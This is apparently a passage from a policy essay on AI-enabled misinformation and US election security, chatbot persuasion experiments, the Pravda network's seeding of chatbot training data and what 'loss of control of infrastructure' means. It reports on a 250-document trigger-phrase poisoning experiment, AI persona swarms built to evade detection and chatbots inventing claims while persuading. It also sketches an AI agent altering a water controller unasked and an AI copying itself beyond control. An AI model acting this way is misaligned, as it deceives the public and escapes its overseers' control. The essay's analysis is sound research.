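There is good evidence of foreign attempts to influence US elections. *US cyber team hasn't been activated yet to protect midterm elections* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes the Election Security Group, a joint team from the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command that oversaw operations against Iranian hackers who meddled in the 2020 election and Russian companies that aimed propaganda at voters in 2024. The evidence on how many people such efforts reach, and how many believe them, is much more mixed, and researchers who measure persuasion often find small effects. But misinformation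 can do serious damage without persuading large numbers of people. For example, a false notice about polling places could matter if it fooled a few thousand people in one close district.

The Trump administration accepts most of this argument. In his cable, Rubio wrote that foreign influence operations and falsehoods "pose a direct threat to U.S. national security". The National Interest's *How the US Can Fight Foreign Malign Influence* (2026) claims that no earlier National Security Strategy took the subject as seriously as the administration's latest one. But the administration rejects the last premise, at least when the audience is American.

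Rubio (2025) gave the fullest official statement of the censorship objection in an article for the conservative magazine *The Federalist*. He argued that a republic trusts ordinary citizens to sift through information and vote accordingly, and that if they need officials to tell them what is disinformation, those officials hold the power. In his view, the government should not choose anyone for this job, even better experts.

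Rubio also cited a 2020 warning from the State Department's Global Engagement Center that a "Russian disinformation apparatus" was behind speculation that the coronavirus was an engineered weapon or came from research in Wuhan. Russian propagandists might well have promoted the idea of a laboratory origin, but that isn't evidence for or against it. Rubio added that the centre listed thousands of social media accounts as channels for foreign propaganda, some merely for sharing articles or following certain users, and sent the lists to the companies for review. If that is accurate, the centre treated citizens who may have been sincere as part of a foreign operation.

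This objection is strong against officials who press companies to delete posts, but much weaker against officials who publish a correction or tell the public that a foreign agency made a particular video. Rubio himself promised to fight false narratives "with true narratives".

### The American closures of 2025

The Justice Department acted first with its *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025), a memo of 5 February in which Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had worked against foreign meddling in elections since 2017. She wanted to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and to end "risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion". She also told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the foreign agent laws only for conduct similar to traditional espionage.

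That same week, CISA, the federal cyber agency, put on leave employees who worked on false election claims. CyberScoop's *CISA election, disinformation officials placed on administrative leave, sources say* cites one source as saying that this affected eight people at CISA and its parent department, two of whom had already left the team. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had told lawmakers that the agency was "far off-mission". Brandon Wales, a former executive director of CISA, put the cost of the work on false election claims at under $2 million, out of an agency budget of about $3 billion. According to CyberScoop, CISA had no office explicitly dedicated to disinformation, although it had run a "Rumor Control" website to correct false claims about the election process.

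KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation* reports that the Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024 because Congress did not extend its mandate, and that the Biden administration reorganised it under a new name. Rubio closed the renamed office the following April, accusing the centre of censorship and of wasting taxpayers' money. Democrats replied that he was giving up ground to Russia and China.

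In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which tracked such campaigns for all the intelligence agencies. In a fact sheet from her office (ODNI), she said the centre was redundant because other intelligence units already monitored foreign efforts to influence Americans, and that the cuts would save at least $7 million a year. She also said the previous administration had used the centre to justify censoring its opponents. Her main example was that officials had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to a newspaper story about Hunter Biden's laptop, which Twitter then removed. She did not specify what the officials had asked the companies to do.

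That story appeared in October 2020, when Trump was president, and the coronavirus report that Rubio criticised was also from that year. These examples therefore do little to support a charge against the Biden administration, though they do support the broader worry that officials may overreach under any president.

#### The critics' reply

*Just Security* denied that the Foreign Malign Influence Center had censored anyone. It said the centre never recommended suppressing a source or told citizens what to believe, but published warnings, including some about Iranian efforts to damage Trump's candidacy. Emerson Brooking of the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which tracks foreign disinformation, told The Journal that Gabbard was ending the centre "in all but name", since by law it continues until the end of 2028. He also disputed that its work was redundant. Gabbard moved the centre's main functions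 to other intelligence units, so the tracking may continue. But Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) argues that spreading the centre's duties across several offices has fragmented them.

Other critics questioned the administration's sincerity. Sullum (2025), in *Marco Rubio Brags About Defending Freedom of Speech While Eagerly Undermining It*, agreed with Rubio that the campaign against disinformation was misguided, but objected that Rubio was at the same time trying to deport anti-Israel activists for their opinions. This makes Rubio inconsistent but does not refute his argument against the centre.

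The cuts went well beyond work on speech. By the time ProPublica published *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections* in the autumn of 2026, CISA had lost more than 1,000 employees, about a third of its staff, and had abandoned much of its work with states on protecting voting systems from hackers. The censorship objection cannot justify abandoning that work, because a security check on a voter database restricts nobody's speech.

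By July 2026 the administration was trying to rebuild federal election security support. *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted* (Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez, 2026) reports that CISA reassigned some of its remaining staff as liaisons to the states less than 100 days before the midterm elections. A CISA official had told congressional staff that the agency could not provide its normal help. States hired private security firms and paid for an information-sharing platform that the federal government used to provide free. State election officials were confident that they had filled most of the gaps, but they had no substitute for national intelligence on foreign threats. In October, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that cooperation among the federal government, states and industry was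 still weakening.

#### What officials may still do

Louisiana and Missouri sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it never decided whether the government had broken the law. According to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the Trump administration settled with the states in March 2026 through a decree that binds the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CISA.

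The agreement quoted in the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* bars these agencies from threatening the companies with punishment to make them remove or demote protected speech. The agencies also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" decisions about content. Officials may still give the companies information to use as they wish, and may call a post inaccurate if they attach no threat. The parties also agreed that labeling speech "misinformation" does not remove its constitutional protection.

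The settlement permits most of what defenders of the closed offices say those offices did. In practice, it may be hard to tell what is permitted from what is forbidden, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill might take a polite warning as a threat.

### A Director of Cognitive Advantage

The administration created a post to exert influence abroad while it cut the offices that monitored foreign influence at home. Shawn Chenoweth became the first Director of Cognitive Advantage at the National Security Council, where his task is to give the president an information option. He told The Cipher Brief, a security news site, that presidents have long lacked one, although they have clear diplomatic, military and economic options.

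Chenoweth measures success by what people do. In one of his examples, American officials negotiating for land for a base would study what motivates the other side besides money. In another, they would induce a terrorist to visit a different café, where an arrest or a strike carries less risk. Neither depends on whether anyone lies. He also said that no government can control the information space and that an advantage gained in the morning may be gone by lunchtime, so the United States has to take part around the clock.

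Rubio could oppose federal monitoring of what Americans post without contradicting himself while Chenoweth tries to influence foreigners. But the two audiences overlap online, and Americans may read messages officials wrote for people abroad.

### The European approach

EU institutions have kept their offices and expanded their work. The EEAS exchanges information with member states through a Rapid Alert System, and in June 2026 it published a report on its activities against FIMI in the previous year (EEAS, 2026). Its mandate is external and it focuses on Russia and China, according to EEAS's *The threat landscape*. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said in March 2026 that AI had taken cognitive warfare "to the next level", a day before the American agencies published a threat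 assessment that omitted AI-made disinformation.

The EU's focus on conduct partly answers Rubio's objection, because an official can show that 5,000 accounts belong to one foreign agency without ruling on whether their posts are true. But the EEAS includes the spread of false or misleading information among its examples of manipulation, so officials sometimes have to judge truth. Its definition also covers behaviour that merely has the potential to harm "values", which a government could interpret very broadly. EU DisinfoLab also noted that because most FIMI is legal, the concept puts pressure on lawmakers to write new rules.

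The Trump administration regards some European regulation as censorship. In May 2025, Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreign officials who are "complicit in censoring Americans" (Deseret News, 2025).

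## Whether AI makes misinformation more dangerous

Governments spread falsehoods abroad long before they had AI, so anyone who calls AI-enabled misinformation a new security threat has to show what the technology adds. The argument has four premises:

1. AI makes false content cheaper and more plentiful.
2. The content persuades people.
3. It reaches people who would not otherwise have met it.
4. The effect is large enough to threaten a state.

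Good evidence shows that AI increases the output of misinformation and that chatbots can change opinions. The evidence that AI helps misinformation reach more people is much weaker, and nobody has shown that AI-made falsehoods changed the result of a national election. Propagandists have probably had better opportunities in wartime than during elections.

### Cheaper propaganda of about the same quality

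The clearest evidence from a real campaign concerns DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, its operators copied stories word for word, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and a partisan American site, and replaced the source's name with their own site's. Then they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including a note that an article took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO.

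Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The operators had published less in the two months before the switch to AI, so the researchers used the busier period before that as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the gain. In a separate test, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, some from before the switch and some from after. Both sets increased readers' agreement with the articles' main claims. The AI articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

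The model also let the operators draw on more sources. Before the switch they depended on outlets that already shared their slant, whereas the model could add the slant to mainstream news and translate Russian material into English. How much labour it saved is harder to judge, because copying and pasting already took almost no work and nobody outside the operation knows how many people ran it. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months. Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 people who published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its 2016 campaign, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Those items included memes and fake personas, which take more work than a copied article.

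Wack and colleagues think DC Weekly's AI text mainly made the site look genuine, so that the operators could plant more than a dozen invented stories there, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One was that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. Although AI helped make the site look credible, the story spread because real people shared it with their followers.

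Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories, which they placed in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, according to an OpenAI report described in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell disinformation services (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

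Some AI-made political content is not meant to deceive. *Generative Propaganda*, which draws on interviews with political consultants, influencers and fact-checkers in India and Taiwan, concludes that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor its main effect. The Indian creators wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. Counting AI-made political content is therefore a poor way to measure AI-made falsehoods.

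### How well chatbots persuade

Conversation changes minds more than reading does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, which covered 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured the effect by comparing these participants' average opinion with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

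The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. This difference matters for propaganda because most of it still consists of posts, articles and videos, which don't allow a back-and-forth.

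Supplying a lot of information was the most effective technique. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training for persuasion made more difference than size, and it made a small model that anyone can download as persuasive as one of OpenAI's leading models of the time. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. On this evidence, personalisation is one of the less important things AI offers a propagandist, although officials often warn about it, as the head of MI5 did in October 2026.

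The same methods made the chatbots less accurate. Overall, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A propagandist may therefore have little reason to make a chatbot lie, but people who talk to it could still come to believe many false things.

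#### Candidates and elections

Attitudes to candidates in the 2024 US presidential race were harder to shift. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a companion study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues, which tested more than 2,300 Americans about two months before the election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The same team tested 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their 2025 elections, and opposition voters there shifted by about 10 points.

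These effects are large by the standards of political campaigns. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both studies, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. As in the British experiments, the chatbots relied on factual claims and were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

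#### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four later experiments that compared AI with skilled people who could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. It also raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as the canvassers did, measured against a control group.

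Speed seems to account for most of the advantage. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the debaters, who by then had also been coached. The advantage would probably shrink where people don't read long replies, such as in the comments under a video. But among people who did read them, the sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

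#### How long the effects last

After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect remained in the British experiments of 2025 and about a third in the American one. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversations. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts this long, but the remaining effect is small enough that a propagandist would have to repeat the conversation or hold it shortly before the vote.

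### From a laboratory effect to votes

Suppose 5 million people in an American state are about to vote, split evenly between two candidates, and a foreign agency wants to use a chatbot to help one of them. The chatbot has to win over some of the 2.5 million people who support the other candidate. The result depends on how many of them talk to the chatbot, how many of those change their minds, and how many are still persuaded on election day.

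David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, gave estimates of the persuasion rate in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. He said that about one in 25 American participants reported a change in voting intention, as did about one in ten in Canada and Poland. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had asked a chatbot about the 2026 election, which is a useful ceiling for exposure. The table assumes that a third of the effect remains after a month. Each person who switches changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it.

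| Opponents who talk to the chatbot | Share who switch | Change in margin if they talk just before voting | Change in margin if they talk a month earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (8%) | 1 in 25 | 16,000 votes (0.32 points) | about 5,300 votes (0.11 points) |
| 20,000 (0.8%) | 1 in 25 | 1,600 votes (0.03 points) | about 530 votes (0.01 points) |
| 200,000 (8%) | 1 in 10 | 40,000 votes (0.8 points) | about 13,300 votes (0.27 points) |

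The row with 20,000 conversations is the most realistic for a foreign agency, although the figure is a guess and may be too high. Pew's 8% used chatbots that mostly do not campaign for anyone, and research reported by Bode and Groome suggests that people ask chatbots for facts, such as the election date, much more often than for advice on whom to support. A foreign agency would have to lure voters to its own chatbot. The table also counts every changed intention as a complete switch between candidates and does not account for chatbots the other side may have.

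Even 530 votes can matter. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency. But elections that close are rare, and a foreign agency would struggle to predict one.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) concludes that chatbots are probably not yet a substantial threat to democratic societies, because it is so hard to get large numbers of people to talk to a persuasive one. Cost is a smaller obstacle. The paper estimates that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional campaigning. At those prices, persuading 8,000 voters would cost less than $600,000.

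A company whose chatbot people already use does not have that problem. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers of persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A government that controlled or pressured a developer could do the same. Exposure could also grow quickly. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (The Standard, 2026) reports a survey of American voters in which one in five planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and two in five had already received election details from an AI search summary. A short summary probably persuades less than a conversation, but people see it without asking for a chatbot's opinion.

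### The elections of 2024

Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 British general election, and 11 in that year's European Parliament and French elections combined. They found no evidence that any of these cases had changed a result. Many experts had expected 2024 to bring the "first AI election", with voters swamped by deepfakes, according to *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (The Fulcrum, 2026).

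Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases of AI use in 2024 elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They argued that the makers of the deceptive material could have produced something similar cheaply without AI, for example by mislabelling old footage. The counts cover only cases that somebody noticed, and video tools have improved greatly since, so they are better evidence about 2024 than about the present.

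### The Iran war

Much larger audiences saw AI fakes after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* (Dale, 2026) reported that videos and images experts had identified as AI-made drew tens of millions of views in less than two weeks. One showed Iranian missiles hitting Tel Aviv, and another showed captured American special forces at gunpoint. BBC Verify later put views of such fakes in the hundreds of millions, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz in *كيف تحولت حرب إيران لفرصة ذهبية لتحقيق الأرباح؟*.

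Accounts associated with the Iranian government shared some of these videos, including one of a burning tower supposedly in Bahrain, to exaggerate Iran's military success. WTOP News' *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026) also describes a Russia-aligned operation that tried to change people's behaviour. The operation circulated a warning, falsely attributed to Israeli intelligence, that Israelis in Germany and the United States should be cautious in public or stay indoors.

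Many other people only wanted clicks. The social media company X responded by temporarily withholding payment for unlabelled AI footage of armed conflict. The war in Ukraine has attracted similar businesses. In March 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) reported that a network of AI-generated YouTube channels had drawn nearly two billion views by covering the war. These figures are stronger evidence of wide reach than any from an election, but one person can account for many views without believing what they watch.

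Fakes may succeed more often in war because people urgently want pictures and have few reliable ones. In Iran, internet shutdowns and censorship kept ordinary people from showing what was happening. In war, a fake can also do harm by deceiving one important person. *Historiallisen suuri huijaus Iranin sodassa leviää kuin kulovalkea*, from the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset, reports that some videos were so convincing that President Trump said he had checked with military leaders whether the scenes were real. A commander who believes that missiles are minutes away may have no time to check and nobody to ask. But nobody appears to have identified a military decision that one of these fakes changed.

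### The American midterms of November 2026

Political advertisers spent more than $187 million on nearly 300 AI-generated ads before the midterms, up from about $50,000 in 2024, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, but Democrats won by a landslide. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and another showed James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible. Both candidates won, as CNA reports in *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

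The election result alone does not show that the ads had no effect, because Republicans were facing widespread discontent and might have lost by more without them. There are better reasons to think the effect was small. Many of the ads were too absurd to believe, and the Democratic strategist Basil Smikle told KPBS that effective ads are often true stories told by real people (*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026). A Texas programmer interviewed for the same article remembered thinking that the ads were obviously fake but could not remember what was in them.

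The ads are also an awkward test of misinformation, because in one of them the fake footage carried the candidate's real words. *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a computer-generated Talarico recited social media posts the real Talarico had written years earlier, with the words "AI generated" in small type in a corner. A Republican strategist in Texas expects viewers to be unable to tell AI ads from ordinary ones by 2028, which would remove one of the likely reasons for this year's failure.

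Foreign campaigns had even less success in finding an audience. US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to sway voters, with apparently minimal effect. The analysis company Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian state-backed operation called Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 automated ones to publish more than 150,000 posts aimed at the United States, Israel and the coming French elections. Most of the fake articles by Iran's invented reporters were about relations with the United States and did not mention the midterms.

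CNA also quotes Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, who cautions that investigators may not have found every attempt. He notes that some may have been stopped quietly and others may come to light much later. A successful covert campaign would be harder to find than a clumsy one, so the known cases may make foreign propagandists look less capable than they are.

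### The sceptics' case

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that most people see little misinformation, while a small minority who already want it see a great deal. Before AI existed, the internet already offered that minority more than they could read, so extra supply changes little. Better quality also adds little, because crude fakes already satisfy people who want to believe them. Personalisation adds little too, because tailored messages work only slightly better than ordinary ones. In 2025, Simon and Altay extended the argument to elections and advised against panic.

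Later evidence supports much of this. In the experiments on 76,977 people, personalisation again had a weak effect, and the foreign accounts of 2026 posted in huge quantities but reached almost nobody. The head of MI5 made a similar point when he called hostile states' trolls less than brilliant. DC Weekly is a partial exception, because AI helped to build a site whose fabricated stories reached members of Congress.

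The sceptics' case applies less well to chatbot conversations, since it mostly concerns articles, images and videos that people find in a feed. A chatbot that shifts opponents' views by several points, and persuades better than professional canvassers, does more than produce the same material faster. It still has to get people to talk to it, and the sceptics remain largely right about the difficulty of reaching an audience. The Iran war is harder for them to explain, because demand for pictures of the fighting went far beyond a fringe of committed believers, and AI could supply convincing pictures of events that had never happened.

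### Distrust and the liar's dividend

Some researchers think election results do not show the main damage from AI misinformation. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, who has studied deepfakes in several countries, told CNA that the bigger threat is a gradual loss of trust in institutions. This is plausible but hard to test, because Americans' trust in their government had been falling for decades before deepfakes existed. A further fall would not be evidence that AI was to blame unless researchers could separate its effect from other causes.

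The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron argued that convincing fakes also give liars a benefit, which they called the "liar's dividend". Once people know that such fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as fake, without making a fake or using AI. This benefit depends on how common people think fakes are, so it could grow even if fakes persuade hardly anyone.

The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, these denials won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but not when they had watched a video of it. The experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available, so false denials of video evidence may work better now.

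*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) argues that generative AI lets every side in a conflict cast permanent doubt on documented events. The public could then ignore a security agency's true warning, or a government could escape blame for something it did, such as the American strikes that hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab on the first day of the Iran war.

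People who turn to a chatbot to settle such doubts may get a wrong answer. Ahmed and other researchers at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, sometimes even when they had generated the material. A liar could quote a chatbot's wrong answer as proof that genuine footage was fake.

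### Swarms of AI personas

The sceptics' point about reach would matter less if propagandists no longer had to wait for people to come to them. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues warned in *Science* in January 2026 about "swarms" of AI personas, in which one system runs many accounts, each with a consistent identity and memory. The accounts join existing communities, coordinate with one another, watch how people react and adjust what they write. They would persuade mainly by creating an impression of agreement, since people tend to adopt views they think others around them share.

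Older networks of automated accounts mostly repost the same messages, which makes them easier for platforms to detect. Accounts in an AI swarm could each write something different and reply to anyone who answered, so they would bring the persuasive power of conversation to people who never meant to talk to a chatbot. In a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, practitioners chose self-running campaigns like these as the most serious information warfare scenario.

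So far, swarms are mainly a forecast. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way conversations with the public, but the operations that investigators exposed before the midterms looked more like the older networks. Platforms can also require proof of identity for new accounts, and may do so more often as AI improves. Warning labels look less promising, because earlier research found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. A well-run swarm would be designed to avoid detection, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that swarms are not in use.

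### Propaganda in chatbots' training data

Propagandists can also reach people through the chatbots they already trust. A chatbot can pick up propaganda from its training text or from web pages it finds when searching for an answer. Developers can block a propaganda site from searches at any time, but removing the site's influence from a trained model is much harder and may require expensive retraining.

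The largest known effort of this kind is the Pravda network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, tested leading chatbots in early 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes this to training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) showed that chatbots, Wikipedia editors and X users were citing the network's pages.

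According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the web archive Common Crawl held only 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024. Chatbots that repeated Pravda's claims in early 2025 were therefore more likely to have found them through web searches than to have learned them from training data. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 of the articles, but even if all of them had been in one monthly release of roughly 2 billion pages, they would have made up only one page in 50,000. Their share of the pages on an obscure subject could be much higher.

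A model does not necessarily learn the text in the Common Crawl archive. The investigators gave a large Meta model the opening sentence of known propaganda articles to see whether it would complete them. It could recite the RT article about biological laboratories, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from Doppelgänger's main site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Many pages from a Chinese operation called Glassbridge were archived without their text because the archive's software could not load it. The investigators could not run the test on Pravda because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

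DFRLab also cites an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a particular trigger phrase. Changing what a model reports about the war in Ukraine is much harder, because the false pages have to compete with many accurate ones.

In other tests, chatbots rarely repeated this propaganda. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues questioned four chatbots in 2025 about claims spread by the Pravda network. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the information was doubtful. The chatbots tended to refer to these sites when asked about topics that reliable outlets had barely covered. NewsGuard's figure was much higher partly because some of its questions assumed that the false claim was true or asked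 the chatbot to write an article promoting it. In the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, chatbots also consistently challenged conspiracy theories about American elections.

These tests cover well-known products from companies that can afford to filter their training data. DFRLab is more worried about smaller developers and makers of freely available models, who rely more on public archives and are less likely to remove low-quality material. These developers could use lists that investigators already publish to exclude the Pravda sites before training. Models trained on archives from late 2025 onwards will give researchers their first real chance to test whether Pravda's articles affect a model's answers when it isn't searching the web.

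## What "loss of control of infrastructure" means

The second danger in official warnings about AI is "loss of control of infrastructure", a phrase even vaguer than "misinformation". Officials use it for at least five different problems that could leave operators unable to run their equipment, and a precaution against one may not protect against the others.

### Five meanings

The town water tank described earlier, with its sensor, controller and inlet valve, can illustrate all five.

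1. An attacker takes over the controls or blinds the operators. A hacker opens the valve remotely, or makes the screen show a half-empty tank when the real one is overflowing. AI may have helped, but a person chose the target.
2. An AI system that the utility installed runs the process badly. After several mild summers it keeps the tank low overnight to save electricity, and the town runs out of water in a heatwave.
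3. An AI agent interferes although nobody told it to. While working on something else, perhaps for another company, it finds the controller on the internet and changes the settings as a step towards finishing its own task.
4. The operators can no longer run the tank without AI. The system works well for ten years, and in that time everyone who knew how to work the valve by hand retires.
5. A supplier or a foreign state can switch off something the utility depends on. The valve and the staff are fine, but the controller needs a cloud service that somebody else can withdraw.

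Lost skills are the hardest of these problems to notice, because the water supply keeps working until the AI stops. Dependence on a supplier can also last for years without causing an outage. The UK government reported in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* that two companies controlled 70% to 90% of the British cloud computing market in 2023, and that customers may find it difficult to switch. Someone who says Britain has "lost control" of its cloud computing may only mean that those companies have a lot of power over it.

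Security analysts used to pay most attention to attackers. *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023), a study from the Alan Turing Institute, argued that analysts should also consider unintended harm. The researchers worried about "improper AI adoption", in which organisations, including those that run infrastructure, install unsuitable AI for fear of missing out. They wanted governments to rule out some uses in advance, so that AI could not take irreversible actions in such organisations without a person's approval.

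*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reviewed government and academic reports on finance, energy and water and found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology. Operators were cautious about using it, partly because they feared errors in critical equipment. But many of the reports did not specify what kind of AI they meant or whether it was in use, so the review may have missed some cases.

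### How engineers describe an attack

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues the methods attackers use against industrial systems. The catalogue separates what operators can see (their "view") from what they can do (their "control"). Attackers can take away or manipulate either one.

In a loss of view, equipment stops reporting, and someone has to restart it or run it on site. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020, since updated with new cases) notes that the physical process may continue unaffected. In December 2025, for example, attackers wiped and damaged devices in Poland's electricity system, and power distributors could no longer monitor the affected facilities.

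MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020) defines a loss of control as a condition in which operators cannot issue commands even after the attackers have stopped interfering. In 2026, attackers changed the passwords on internet-connected controllers at American water utilities. Staff could no longer command equipment such as water towers and sewage pumping stations, and would have stayed locked out even if the attackers had left immediately.

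Manipulation of view means feeding operators false information. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, replayed recorded readings to hide its activity from operators, according to MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020). False readings can be more dangerous than a blank screen, because operators who trust them may give a command that wrecks the plant, while operators who see a blank screen know something is wrong and can send a colleague to look.

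Manipulation of control means attackers change settings or send their own commands. MITRE's *Manipulation of Control* (2020) describes how a student in Łódź, Poland, recorded the signals that controlled the city's trams and replayed them from a remote control. This derailed four trams and injured twelve people.

MITRE also has a term for temporary lockouts, "denial of control". *Denial of Control* (2020) gives the example of a 2017 false alarm in Dallas, when emergency staff could not turn off the city's sirens from their headquarters.

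A serious attack can combine several of these. In Ukraine in 2015, a hacking group called Sandworm opened circuit breakers through the operators' control screens, cutting power to their customers. The group also overwrote the software on devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators could not close the breakers again from the control room and had to restore much of the power by hand.

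The catalogue covers only attacks, but operators can also lose view or control through an accident. The terms are useful for AI because they describe the operators' situation without specifying who or what caused it.

### Losing control of an AI system

AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and is hard or impossible to stop. Such a system could copy itself to computers around the world without interfering with any infrastructure. A utility can also lose control of its infrastructure without any AI involved, for example when a hacker locks it out of the controls of its water tower. The two meanings overlap only when an AI system that nobody controls interferes with infrastructure.

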